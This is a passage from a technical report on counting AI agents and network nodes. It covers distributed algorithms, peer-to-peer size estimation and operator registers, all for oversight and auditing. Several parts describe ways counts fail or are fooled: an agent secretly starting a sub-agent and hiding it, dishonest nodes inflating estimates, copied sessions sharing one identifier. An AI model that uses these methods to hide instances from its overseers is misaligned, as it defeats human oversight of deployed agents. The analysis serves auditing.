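One such method uses neighbour lists. Each node sends out a list of its own identifier and those of its neighbours, and forwards every list it receives. It stops when it has a list from every node that appears in any list, and its answer is the number of lists. On the line of five, node 1 receives node 2's list, which includes node 3, so it waits for node 3's list. That list includes node 4, whose list includes node 5. Node 5's list adds no new nodes, so node 1 stops with the answer 5.

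The algorithm can't stop too early in a fixed, connected network of honest nodes. Suppose a node stopped while some nodes had not reported. Because the network is connected, at least one node that had reported would be linked to one that had not. Its list would include the missing node, so the stopping condition would not hold.

The neighbour-list test needs one step for the nodes to learn who their neighbours are and at most D more for the lists to spread, which makes five steps for the line of five. It needs more memory than the aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm. With N = 1,000 and d = 20, each node stores 1,000 lists of about 21 identifiers, or about 21,000 identifiers, which is over 200 times that algorithm's 95 numbers. This could be too much for a cheap sensor, but an AI agent can handle it easily. At 128 bits each, 21,000 identifiers take up about 336 kilobytes, and the software around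 the model can store and compare them without using the model.

### Networks whose links change

Neighbour lists are less reliable if links change while the nodes are writing them. For example, suppose a network has three nodes, and node 1 writes its list while the links are 1–2 and 2–3, so its list contains only node 2. Link 1–3 then replaces link 2–3, and node 2 writes a list containing only node 1. The network was connected throughout, but nodes 1 and 2 have listed only each other, so they will stop with the answer 2 instead of 3. The nodes can avoid this by all writing their lists in the same round.

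*Distributed Computation in Dynamic Networks* (Kuhn, Lynch and Oshman, 2010) introduces a method that needs no lists. In every round, an adversary may rearrange all the links as long as the network stays connected. Each node has a unique identifier but is given no bound on the network's size, and in each round it sends out all the identifiers it has. Because the network is connected, each node receives at least one new identifier per round until it has them all, so after t rounds it has either at least t + 1 identifiers or all of them.

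Kuhn and colleagues use this for a simple stopping rule, in which a node halts when the number of rounds exceeds the number of identifiers it has. Di Luna and Viglietta (2026) note in *Computation in Anonymous Directed Dynamic Networks* that the node can halt as soon as the two numbers are equal, so all N nodes finish in round N.

The same paper reduces the number of rounds that anonymous nodes with leaders need for the count. With one leader, nodes can terminate within 2N − 1 rounds instead of 3N − 2. With two or more leaders, they need at most 2N − 2 rounds, as long as there are also ordinary nodes. Unique identifiers therefore save at most N − 1 rounds.

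The rule of Kuhn and colleagues requires messages long enough to hold up to N identifiers. They also give a method for short messages, which has no bound on the number of nodes and instead tries guesses of k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each guess, the node with the smallest identifier invites others one at a time to join its committee, up to a maximum size of k. If some nodes remain outside, the guess was too low and the nodes double it. *Faster Information Dissemination in Dynamic Networks via Network Coding* (2011) uses the same doubling method, starting from a guess of two. Short messages make the count extremely slow. Based on the phase lengths, a network of 1,000 nodes would need about 2.8 million rounds before the guess of 1,024 succeeded.

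The table compares the methods for 1,000 nodes with 20 neighbours each, assuming 50 residues and a diameter of 4. It leaves out the two preliminary exchanges of the aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm.

| Method | Steps if N_max = 1,000 | Steps if N_max = 10,000 | Items stored per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-and-broadcast | 4,001 | 40,001 | 95 |
| All-2-All, stopping by N_max | 999 | 9,999 | 1,000 |
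| Neighbour lists | 5 | 5 | 21,000 |
| Comparing rounds with identifiers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

N_max thus gives the nodes a deadline, which two of the four methods don't need. If a platform's rules or the hardware provide a bound, it is still useful as a check, since any total above it must be wrong, but it can't correct for nodes that never took part.

### AI agents as nodes

AI agents satisfy some of these assumptions easily and others hardly at all.

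Giving each agent a unique identifier is easy, although a copied session may keep its old one. On the line of five, the effect of a duplicate depends on which nodes share it. If nodes 2 and 4 share an identifier, node 3 treats them as one neighbour and sends each of them 1 instead of ½, so both reach a count of 3. The other nodes then treat the second residue's broadcast as a repeat, and every node ends up with 3. If nodes 1 and 5 share an identifier, the total is still 5, because neither of them broadcasts a subtotal. All-2-All would give 4 in both cases.

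Fixed links are less realistic. An agent may exchange messages with a sub-agent for a minute and never contact it again, and the pseudocode has no rule for a link that disappears between a leaf's announcement and the delivery of its count. Kuhn and colleagues give a method that tolerates changing links but still assumes a fixed set of nodes. They do not regard this assumption as a fundamental limitation, but they left the case of nodes that come and go to later work.

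The nodes also have to stay synchronised, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need an additional mechanism for this. Each step has to be long enough for the slowest participant. If the software around each agent can answer within a second, 4,001 steps take about 67 minutes. If sessions last five minutes, every agent present at the start would be gone long before the end. The neighbour-list test would take five seconds, so churn would be a minor problem. If each step has to wait, say, one minute for the agents themselves to finish what they are doing, the 4,001 steps take almost three days.

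Paused agents cause a related difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues observe that nodes generally can't solve any non-trivial problem if some of them are asleep at the start and don't participate. The nodes can count themselves if one begins and its messages wake the others, provided that during every two consecutive rounds some set of links connecting all the nodes stays in place. This works for paused agents that resume when they get a message, but if an agent needs a human to restart it, its parent would have to report it. The aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm can handle such reports because it adds up whatever numbers the nodes start with. If each agent starts with the number of its paused sub-agents instead of 1, the final total is the number of paused sub-agents in the deployment.

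Connectedness is probably the least realistic assumption. Two jobs that the same company starts separately may never exchange a message. If one has five agents and the other twenty, each group of agents will count only itself and treat the result as final. Setting N_max = 25 doesn't reveal the problem, because both counts are below the bound. Someone outside has to know that there are two groups and add their counts.

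### One crash or one false message

The aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm has no protection against crashes, and the damage depends on when a node crashes. Suppose node 1 on the line of five crashes, leaving four nodes running.

If it crashes before the preliminary exchanges, the others form a line of four and correctly count 4. If it crashes after handing over its count in step 1, the total is 5, which is out of date but still defensible because it was correct when the count began.

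A crash between these two moments is much worse. Node 1 has announced that it is becoming a leaf but never sends its count, so node 2 still lists it as active. Node 2 receives ½ from node 3, which brings its own count to 1.5. It then follows the rules, becoming a leaf and sending the whole 1.5 to node 1, the only neighbour it still lists as active. That count is lost too. Only the 2.5 at node 4 survives, and all four remaining nodes agree on a total of 2.5, half the original count.

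This total is clearly wrong because it is a fraction, but a crash can also produce a plausible whole number. The same crash on the line of nine gives a total of 6, although nine nodes were running at the start and eight are still running.

Crashes do less harm to the methods that keep identifiers. If node 1 crashes during All-2-All, the others count 4 or 5, depending on whether it sent its identifier first. In the neighbour-list test, the other nodes wait indefinitely for a node that they have mentioned but that crashed before reporting. They don't produce a wrong count, and an investigator can tell from the missing identifier where to look. If the nodes stopped waiting after a time limit, their count would be a lower limit, provided that all the lists were honest.

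The algorithm is vulnerable to false messages for the same reason it is vulnerable to crashes. If node 2 broadcasts 97.5 instead of 2.5, every node on the line of five ends up with a total of 100. If it broadcasts 0.5, they end up with 3. The only relevant check in the pseudocode is the bound N_max, which would catch the total of 100 only if it were lower than 100. An auditor couldn't break down the 97.5 afterwards, because it doesn't show which nodes contributed to it. In All-2-All, a dishonest node would have to invent 95 identifiers to raise the count from 5 to 100, and an auditor could try to contact each of them.

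For a deployment of AI agents, the benefit of keeping a list of identifiers therefore far outweighs the memory it uses. But a list can't reveal an agent whose only neighbour hides it. If node 4 leaves node 5 out of its neighbour list and doesn't forward node 5's messages, the other nodes receive four lists that name only nodes 1 to 4. They stop with the answer 4, as they would if node 5 did not exist. An agent that secretly starts a sub-agent and is its only link to the others can hide it in the same way.

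## Estimating the size of a peer-to-peer network

A peer-to-peer network connects its participants' computers directly, without a central server. BitTorrent, Bitcoin and the storage network IPFS (InterPlanetary File System) are examples. Nobody keeps a complete membership list, and participants join and leave constantly, so exact methods such as aggregate-and-broadcast work poorly, and researchers usually estimate the size instead.

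An estimate can also need much less memory than an exact count. In *On Counting the Population Size*, Berenbrink, Kaaser and Radzik (2019) report that N nodes interacting in random pairs need at least on the order of N memory states to count themselves exactly, and at least on the order of log N to estimate their number to within a constant factor. Ignoring constants, a million nodes would need a million states for an exact count and about twenty for an estimate. The disadvantage, as Saha and colleagues point out, is that more accurate estimates take longer.

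### Averaging by gossip

In a gossip protocol, each node repeatedly exchanges data with a randomly chosen neighbour. Jelasity and Montresor (2004), in *Epidemic-Style Proactive Aggregation in Large Overlay Networks*, use such exchanges to count nodes. One node starts with the value 1 and all the others start with 0. Whenever two nodes make contact, both replace their values with the average of the two. This never changes the total, which stays at 1, so as the values even out, each node's value x approaches 1/N. The node then calculates

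N ≈ 1/x.

Suppose there are four nodes, and A starts with 1 while B, C and D start with 0. A and B average their values, so both hold ½. Then A averages with C, and B with D, which leaves all four with ¼. Each node takes the reciprocal of its value and gets N = 4.

Jelasity and Montresor measure time in cycles, and every node starts one exchange per cycle. If nodes can choose partners at random from the whole network, each cycle reduces the variance of the values to about 30% of what it was, regardless of network size. A larger network still needs a few more cycles because its values converge to a smaller average. At that rate, the typical error falls below 1% after about 14 cycles with 1,000 nodes and about 20 with a million. Averaging is much slower if values have to travel along long chains of neighbours.

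Someone also has to choose the node that starts with 1. If two nodes both start with 1 without noticing, the total is 2 and the estimate is half what it should be. Jelasity and Montresor let several nodes start separate counts, each labelled with the starter's identifier. An appendix to *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits* (2018) describes a way to avoid this choice. Every node draws a random number u and starts its own count with u in place of 1, and the nodes keep only the count with the smallest u. They end up with u and approximately u/N, from which they can estimate N.

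Lost messages can change the total. If A sends its 1 to B, and B moves to ½ but its reply gets lost, A stays at 1 and the total rises from 1 to 1.5. The push-sum method, from Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke's *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information* (2003), doesn't need replies. In the version in *Push-sum on random graphs* (2017), each node holds two numbers, x and y, and in every step it divides both equally among itself and the nodes it sends to. For a count, x starts at 1 on one node and 0 on the rest, while y starts at 1 everywhere. A node that receives few messages gets less of both numbers, so the ratio x/y still approaches 1/N. Once the ratios have evened out, a lost message has little effect on them because it removes x and y in the same proportion.

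A crash removes whatever the node was holding. The table shows what happens if one of the example's four nodes crashes and the other three keep running.

| Crash | Total left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, before any exchange | 0 | No finite answer |
| B, after its exchange with A | ½ | 6 |
| D, at the same moment | 1 | 3 |
| Any node, once all four hold ¼ | ¾ | 4 |

The estimate of 6 is double the number of survivors. A lost count makes the result too high here, because the nodes divide by what is left, whereas in the aggregate-and-broadcast algorithm it makes the result too low. Crashes in the first few cycles can cause the largest errors, because a handful of nodes then hold nearly the whole total.

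Jelasity and Montresor restart the count regularly, and nodes that join during one count wait for the next. They simulated a network whose size varied between 90,000 and 110,000 nodes, with some extra turnover, and restarted the count every 30 cycles. The estimates followed the true size closely, but each described the network as it had been 30 cycles earlier. With one-second cycles, the delay would be half a minute. If agents run for five minutes each, about a tenth of them would be replaced in that time.

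Other methods repair the total without restarting. In *Dynamic Approaches to In-Network Aggregation* (2008), each node keeps pulling its value slightly back towards its starting value. This lets the network recover from crashes but limits how accurate the estimate can become. *Fault-Tolerant Aggregation* (Almeida, Baquero and colleagues, 2011) combines ordinary averaging with flow-updating, in which nodes keep their starting values and record how much has passed over each link. If B crashes while holding ½ that came from A, A can cancel the transfer and return to 1.

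None of this protects against a dishonest node. If a node reports 1 in every exchange, the values at all the other nodes gradually rise to 1, which gives an estimated network size of one. If it always reports 0, the total falls toward 0 and the estimate grows without limit.

### The smallest of many random numbers

*Extrema Propagation*, by Baquero, Almeida and Menezes, describes a faster method that needs neither a starting node nor identifiers. Each node draws a list of K random numbers from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and sends the list to its neighbours. For each position on the list, a node keeps the smallest number it has seen and passes that on. Eventually all the nodes hold the same K minima.

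The more nodes take part, the smaller the minima become. The smallest of N such draws is 1/N on average, so the K minima add up to about K/N. The estimate is

N ≈ (K − 1) / (sum of the K minima).

Using K − 1 instead of K corrects a slight upward bias. If K = 1,000 and the minima add up to 2, the estimate is 999/2, or about 500 nodes.

The relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by N) is 1/√(K − 2), which doesn't depend on N. With K = 1,000 it is about 3% for any network, or 16 nodes out of 500 and 32,000 out of a million. Baquero and colleagues tested the formula on simulated values for up to about a million nodes. They stored each number in five bits, rounded down to a power of two, and applied a small correction for the rounding.

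| K | Predicted error | Observed error | Size of one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.4% | 36.5% | 7 bytes |
| 100 | 10.1% | 10.5% | 63 bytes |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 625 bytes |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6,250 bytes |

K has to be 38,418 for an estimate to be within 1% of N with 95% confidence. At five bits per number, the list is only 24 kilobytes, which the software around an AI agent could send easily, though Baquero and colleagues thought a K this large would make the messages too large. Using more resources can make the error arbitrarily small, as *Distributed privacy-preserving network size computation* (2013) points out, but no choice of K makes the result exact.

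Lost and repeated messages do little harm. A number that arrives twice doesn't change a minimum, and if a message gets lost, the next one from the same node contains the same numbers or smaller ones.

The minima reach every node after as many rounds as the network's diameter. Since the nodes don't know the diameter, they stop when their lists haven't changed for a set number of rounds. This rule doesn't guarantee that the lists are final. In simulated random networks of 10,000 nodes with K = 1,000, no node went more than three rounds without a change before it had the final list. In networks spread over an area, like sensors with short-range radios, the longest such gap was ten rounds, or 46 with K = 10. A single distant node is especially easy to miss. If it joins 1,000 others that have already compared their lists, there is a 37% chance that none of its 1,000 numbers is a new minimum.

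Churn raises the estimate because a node's numbers stay in the list after it leaves. Without a restart, the method estimates how many nodes have ever taken part. *Dynamic Max-Consensus and Size Estimation of Anonymous Multi-Agent Networks* (2020) uses maxima that the nodes keep updating as the network changes, but this adds some error because no node knows the current maxima exactly. Copies of one saved agent session could make the estimate too low. If their random number generators resume from the same state, they all draw the same numbers and count as one node.

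One dishonest node can inflate the estimate by any amount. With 500 honest nodes, the minima average 0.002. If one node sends a list with 0.00002 in all 1,000 positions, that value replaces nearly all the true minima across the network, the sum drops from 2 to about 0.02, and every node's estimate rises to about 50,000.

A node can inflate the estimate without submitting a suspicious list of identical numbers by drawing its 1,000 numbers from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/500 instead of 1. Its list is then statistically indistinguishable from the combined minima of 500 real nodes, and the estimate rises to about 1,000. Nobody can detect this from the numbers, because they carry no identifiers. Honest nodes can use the same method to report agents that can't take part. For example, an agent with five paused sub-agents can draw its numbers with a mean of 1/6 to represent all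 six.

It is much harder for one node to make the estimate too low. It can leave out its own numbers, but it can't remove small numbers that reach the other nodes by another route. In a well-connected network of mostly honest nodes, an estimate far above the truth is therefore more likely than one far below it. This gives little assurance to an auditor who suspects an operator of hiding agents, because an operator who controls the software can exclude as many as it wants.

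### Capture and recapture

Averaging and minima both require the nodes to run a special program. Capture and recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, needs only two samples and a way to recognise nodes that appear in both. If the samples contain n₁ and n₂ nodes and share m of them, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two samples of 1,000 nodes have 50 nodes in common. Nodes from the first sample then make up 5% of the second. If the second sample is representative, the first sample also makes up about 5% of the whole network, so the network has about 1,000 × 1,000 / 50 = 20,000 nodes.

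The error depends mainly on how many nodes the two samples share. With 50 shared nodes, the typical error is about 13%, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 15,000 to 26,000 nodes. Two samples of 2,000 nodes each would share about 200, which would halve the error.

These figures assume that every node is equally likely to appear in a sample and that the two samples are independent. In practice, some nodes are much easier to find than others. Suppose a network of 20,000 nodes has 2,000 that are always online and 18,000 that rarely are, and each sample of 1,000 contains 500 of each kind. An always-online node then has a 1/4 chance of appearing in a given sample, and each of the others has a 1/36 chance. On average, the samples share 2,000 × (1/4)² = 125 of the always-online nodes and 18,000 × (1/36)² ≈ 14 of the rest. With 139 shared nodes, the estimate is about 7,200, little more than a third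 of the true size. The usual 95% interval would be about 6,200 to 8,400, far below the true size.

The estimate can also be too high. If one observer mostly finds nodes in Europe and another mostly finds nodes in Asia, their samples overlap too little. Churn between the two samples has the same effect. If 30% of the nodes in the first sample leave before the second and new ones replace them, the expected overlap in the original example falls from 50 to 35, and the estimate rises from 20,000 to about 28,600. A node that changes its identifier looks like one that has left and been replaced. The estimate doesn't include nodes that can't appear in either sample.

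*Monitoring Data Requests in Decentralized Data Storage Systems* (2021) applies the method to IPFS with monitoring nodes that stay connected and record the nodes they encounter. According to the paper, these records may not be independent random samples, because IPFS doesn't select a node's connections uniformly. The monitors also never drop a connection themselves and do little to search for new nodes.

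For AI agents, the two samples could come from the access logs of two web services. Very active agents would be more likely to appear in both logs, so the estimate would tend to be too low. But an agent that uses a different access token at each service would never appear as a match, which would make the estimate too high. An auditor who doesn't know which problem is larger can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

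### What a crawl of IPFS counts

IPFS nodes find each other through a distributed hash table, an address table divided among many of the nodes. The table uses the Kademlia design, as BitTorrent's does. Each node has an identifier called a peer ID and a routing table that lists some of the other nodes. A crawler starts from a few well-known nodes, requests their routing tables, contacts the nodes listed there, and continues until it finds no new ones.

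Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, crawled IPFS 360 times between 1 April and 1 May 2026, once every two hours. They found an average of 8,166 nodes per crawl, excluding those they couldn't reach or whose routing tables they couldn't read completely. A crawl took 6 minutes and 48 seconds on average.

The network changes during those minutes. A node that leaves before the crawler contacts it still appears in other nodes' routing tables, but the crawler can't reach it. A node that joins late may be missing because the crawler has already read the tables that would have listed it. A node that leaves just after the crawler contacts it stays in the count, along with any newcomer that replaces it. The total therefore doesn't describe the network at any single moment. If 8,166 AI agents were running at any given time and each ran for five minutes, about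 19,300 would run at some point during a crawl of this length.

Faster crawls reduce this problem, but *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023) points out that a crawler must also wait a long time for slow nodes to answer to get a complete list. This waiting gives the network more time to change during the crawl.

A crawl also misses IPFS clients, which send queries about the address table but, unlike servers, don't answer them. Routing tables list only servers, so 8,166 is a count of reachable servers and sets no upper limit on the number of participants. The monitors in the capture-and-recapture study can observe clients too, because clients connect to them. A crawler would also miss an AI agent that makes requests but accepts no incoming connections. Internet scans for computers running AI models have the same problem.

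Combining many crawls produces a much larger count than a single crawl does. *The Cloud Strikes Back* reports 53,898 distinct peer IDs across 101 crawls, more than six times the average that Ramirez and colleagues found in a single crawl. The studies are years apart, so this comparison doesn't show how the network's size has changed, but churn alone can produce a gap of that size. If every crawl finds 8,000 nodes and 5% of them have peer IDs that no earlier crawl has found, 101 crawls collect 8,000 + 100 × 400 = 48,000 peer IDs, even though the network never grows. *The Cloud Strikes Back* warns that the combined figure counts short-lived nodes too heavily and counts a node again each time it generates a new peer ID.

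Measurements of how long nodes stay online help to separate churn from growth. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) reports more than 9,500 crawls of the network, made every 30 minutes, with repeated visits to the discovered nodes to measure session lengths. An overseer who has only a combined list of the agents seen over time can't tell a large, stable deployment from a small one that often replaces its agents.

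IPFS nodes can also estimate the number of servers without a crawl. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2023) describes a method based on how densely peer IDs fill the range of possible values. Peer IDs are effectively random numbers between 0 and 2²⁵⁶. A node picks a random key in this range and looks up the 20 peer IDs closest to it. With N servers, the expected distance to the i-th closest is

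2²⁵⁶ × i / (N + 1).

If the twentieth-closest node to a key is at a distance of 1/400 of the whole range, N is about 20 × 400 − 1 = 7,999. The distance for a single key varies by about 22%, so the node making the estimate combines the results for several keys. It already has to make such lookups every ten minutes to keep its routing table up to date, so it can update its first estimate without extra lookups.

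This estimate is much harder to inflate than one based on minima. An attacker doesn't know which keys a node will pick, so the attacker has to add false identities throughout the range. According to the paper, distorting the result significantly would take about as many false identities as the network has nodes.

Ramirez and colleagues estimated the network's composition instead of its size. They ran ten IPFS nodes, five as servers and five as clients, and calculated what share of the nodes in their routing tables were in each country or with each cloud company. Routing tables favour nodes that have been online for a long time, so the researchers restarted their nodes after every measurement to clear the tables. The shares closely matched those from full crawls. In simulations using the April data, ten randomly chosen nodes were enough to keep the error below 10% for common categories, but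 rarer categories needed larger samples. Converting a share into a number of nodes would still require a separate estimate of the network's size.

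## An operator counting its own agents

Counting should be easiest for a company that runs its own agents. It can give every agent an identifier, log each start and stop, and make the software around the model report to a central list. But a large company's agents may run on several cloud services and thousands of employees' laptops, so no single machine can observe them all.

Anthropic published a count of its own agents in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and all the agents that its customers run. It also leaves open what counts as one agent, and the total would depend on whether sub-agents and paused sessions are included.

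News reports differ on which agents the figure covers. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, limits it to the "main internal platform". Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives it as over 30,000 agents "at the company". If Soni's narrower scope is right, the figure is a lower limit for the company, although Ghaffary's wording makes it look like the total.

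Mint also reports that every action of these agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That rate is plausible for agents that often wait for code to finish running, so the two figures are at least compatible. But monitoring every action on one platform can't reveal agents that run elsewhere.

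Outsiders cannot yet verify Anthropic's count. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's internal use of agents in dollars. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Converting these figures into a number of agents requires an hourly price per agent. At an assumed $10 an hour, $2,400 buys 240 agent-hours, or an average of ten agents running around the clock. At an assumed $50 an hour, it buys an average of two. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would underestimate total usage, because the heaviest users account for so much of the spending.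 The median and 90th percentile together imply a mean of at least 0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260 a day.

### A register with leases

A company can keep a live count with a register that removes entries unless they are renewed. When an agent starts, the software around it signs in with a unique identifier and receives a lease that lasts, say, five minutes. The software renews the lease every minute while the agent runs and signs out when the agent finishes. If the agent crashes, the renewals stop, and the register removes the entry when the lease expires.

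An agent that ends without signing out stays on the register until its lease expires, at most five minutes later. If 10,000 agents an hour end this way, the register contains up to 10,000 × 5/60 ≈ 833 dead agents at any moment. With renewals every minute, an agent has between four and five minutes left on its lease when it ends, so the usual number is about 750. The operator can estimate how many to subtract by counting lapsed leases in the register, because each of these agents later produces one.

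The calculation assumes that agents stop at a steady rate. If a data centre loses power and 5,000 agents stop at once, all 5,000 stay on the list for at least four minutes.

A shorter lease leaves fewer dead entries but makes a network fault more likely to remove live agents. The table assumes 30,000 running agents that renew five times per lease, with 10,000 an hour ending without signing out.

| Lease | Dead agents listed, at most | Renewals per second | Outage after which live agents start to drop off |
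|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 83 | 5,000 | 24 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 500 | 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 42 | 48 minutes |

A five-minute lease looks like a reasonable compromise for most companies. An hour-long lease could make the count a third too high, and with a 30-second lease a brief network fault could empty the register while every agent was still running.

Laptops cause trouble with any of these settings. When an employee closes the lid, the agent freezes and its lease lapses. If the agent resumes when the lid opens and signs in under a new identifier, any total of the day's agents will include it twice.

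### A slow agent or a dead one

Suppose the register has received nothing from an agent for five minutes. The agent may have crashed, or it may be running normally while its renewals are stuck in a congested network. The register has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule based on those messages gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. The rings of three and six nodes posed the same difficulty. Sending the agent a query doesn't help, because the network can also delay the query or the reply.

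An agent's silence proves that it has stopped only if there is a limit on how late its renewals can arrive. Inside a single data centre, an operator may be able to guarantee that every renewal goes out on time and arrives within ten seconds. If an agent renews every 60 seconds, a silence of more than 70 seconds then means that it has stopped. No operator can guarantee this for an agent running on a laptop connected to hotel Wi-Fi.

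The register should therefore list overdue agents separately. "29,000 renewed in the last 70 seconds, 1,000 overdue" is more useful to an investigator than "30,000" or "29,000", because the investigator can then look for the 1,000. A lapsed lease is better evidence that an agent is no longer running if the software also stops any agent whose lease has lapsed, though this method matters mainly for shutdown orders.

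### Checking the register against the logs

Logs of starts and stops provide a second way to calculate the number of running agents. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, says that

average number running = start rate × average lifetime.

The same formula gave the average of ten for the five-minute sessions near the beginning of this report. It works because both sides measure total running time. If 240,000 agents start in a day and run for 45 minutes on average, they run for 180,000 hours in total. Dividing that by 24 hours gives an average of 7,500 agents running at a time.

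If the register shows an average of 8,250 for the same day, dead entries could explain the difference. With 10,000 starts an hour, there are also about 10,000 ends an hour. If none of those agents signs out, a five-minute lease with one-minute renewals adds about 750 entries. If the register instead shows only 6,000, some agents are probably logging their starts without signing in.

Little's law also shows that a figure like Anthropic's 30,000 isn't enough to work out turnover. It could come from 60,000 starts an hour with an average lifetime of half an hour, or 5,000 starts an hour with an average lifetime of six hours. The first means 1.44 million new agents a day and the second 120,000, so an investigator who had to examine all of them would have twelve times as much work in the first case.

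The formula needs the mean lifetime. Using the median instead can give a very wrong count. Suppose 12,000 agents start every hour, and 90% of them run for one minute while 10% run for five hours. The median lifetime is one minute, which would give a count of 200 running agents. The mean is 30.9 minutes, which gives the correct count of 6,180.

Real durations are also uneven. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which the median work step in Claude Code took about 45 seconds, while one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes. A session can contain many such steps. Lifetimes may also change over time. Anthropic observes that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 and suggests that this may have altered the mix of sessions. An operator therefore shouldn't combine this month's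 start rate with last month's average lifetime.

Long-running agents are easy to leave out, because an agent that hasn't finished has no lifetime in the logs. It is safer to add up all the running time within the day, including time from agents that started earlier or are still running, and divide by 24 hours. If an agent crashed, the operator can use the time of its last logged action as the end time, though this makes the total slightly too low.

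Even a correct daily average can hide a peak. An operator that ran 15,000 agents for twelve hours and none for the other twelve would average 7,500, but it would have exceeded a cap of 10,000 simultaneous agents for half the day.

This check depends on logs that group actions into whole sessions, which a company that supplies a model to others may not have. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of Anthropic's study, Anthropic's public API data showed individual tool calls, and the company couldn't reconstruct full agent sessions from them. Customers would have to provide the start and stop of each session from their own logs.

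### Adding up counts from several machines

A company that keeps separate registers for its data centres, cloud accounts and offices can miscount its agents if some of them move between registers during the count. Suppose machine A has five agents and machine B has three, making eight in all, and one agent moves from A to B. If A reports before the move and B reports after it, the total is 5 + 4 = 9. If A reports after the agent has left and B reports before it has arrived, the total is 4 + 3 = 7.

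*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a method that avoids both errors without synchronised clocks. It assumes that every link delivers all messages in the order they were sent. One machine records its count and then sends a marker on each of its outgoing links before sending anything else. When another machine receives its first marker, it does the same. Each machine also notes any agents that arrive on a link after it recorded its count but before that link's marker arrives, because those agents were in transit. The total is the sum of the recorded counts and the agents in transit.

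In the example, suppose A records five agents, sends its marker and then sends the agent. The marker reaches B first, so B records three and the total is eight. Now suppose B starts the snapshot while the agent is on its way. B records three and later notes one arrival, and A records four when B's marker reaches it. The total is again 3 + 1 + 4 = 8.

Agents that start or finish during the snapshot can still produce a total that was never true. Suppose A records five, one of A's agents then finishes, and B starts a new agent just before the marker arrives, so B records four. The snapshot total is nine, but the real number went from eight to seven and back to eight. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm guarantees only a state that the system could have been in, given the messages between the machines. The error is small for a large fleet. If 30,000 agents are running and 60,000 start each hour, about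 67 start and 67 finish during a four-second snapshot, so the total is off by at most about 67.

A simpler method is for every machine to save its list of identifiers at exactly two o'clock, which works if their clocks agree closely. Merging the lists then removes duplicates. A machine sending an agent elsewhere has to keep the agent on its list until the receiving machine confirms that the agent has arrived, so that the count includes agents in transit. Neither method works if a laptop is offline. Chandy and Lamport's snapshot could not finish without the laptop's marker, and the merged list would omit the laptop's agents.

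### What an identifier identifies

All these methods depend on each instance having its own identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare their proposed identifiers to one that picks out a particular Boeing 747 rather than the type of aircraft. Many identifiers in use are less specific.

For example, by 2026 some companies' agents were cryptographically signing their web requests, using schemes such as Web Bot Auth. The software makes the signature with a private key, and the website checks it against a public key the company has published. A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the company's private key. If all the company's agents share that key, the signature doesn't show which agent made the request.

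If a website receives 1,000 requests signed with one such key, its owner can conclude only that at least one agent was active, because the requests could have come from one agent or from as many as 1,000. A signature may also contain a random number that prevents others from reusing the signature, but this number changes with every request, so counting the different numbers gives only the number of requests.

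The company could include an instance identifier in the signed part of each request, or give each instance its own key, signed with the company's key. The website would then have a useful count of the agents that visited it, as long as the company issued one identifier per agent. One identifier per agent can't be assumed in registers open to anyone.

Copying an agent can make the register undercount. An agent's saved state can include its memory, identifier, private key and current lease. If someone restores that state on two machines, both agents sign in under the same identifier and produce valid signatures. The register shows them as one entry, which remains active until both have stopped.

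This can happen without bad intent. Suppose an operator's software automatically restores an agent from its saved state whenever its lease lapses. If the original was only slow, two agents are then doing the same job under one identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded instance keep its old identifier. This works well if the original has stopped, but over an unreliable network the operator can't always be sure that it has. It would be safer to give every restored agent a new identifier and record the old one as its predecessor. The operator could then merge the two entries after confirming that the original had stopped.

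A register can also detect copies by changing an agent's password at each renewal. Suppose two copies of an agent both start with password 7. The first to renew receives password 8, so when the second tries to renew with 7, the register has evidence of a duplicate. An agent that missed the register's reply and tried again would also send 7. To distinguish a retry from a copy, each new request needs a fresh random number, which a retry reuses. A copy that never renews its lease remains hidden, but can still sign web requests with the original's key.

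### How complete company inventories are

Most available figures on company inventories come from surveys by firms that sell software for managing AI. In a widely repeated figure from an article on agent sprawl (the uncontrolled spread of agents through an organisation), IBM states that only 18% of organisations have a current and complete inventory of their AI agents.

The figure appears to come from IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026), where it covers more than agents. The institute and the Dubai Future Foundation surveyed 1,006 senior executives in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that 18% of organisations had a current inventory of their AI, including models, assistants and workflows as well as agents. The survey also found that 27% of organisations knew where their AI was in use.

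The change from "AI" to "AI agents" matters because an organisation that has lost track of some old models could still have every agent on record. A complete inventory of all its AI, however, must include all its agents. If the executives answered correctly, at least 18% of the organisations therefore have a complete list of their agents. But the executives were reporting on their own organisations, and an executive can easily believe that a list is complete when it isn't, so the true share could be higher or lower than 18%.

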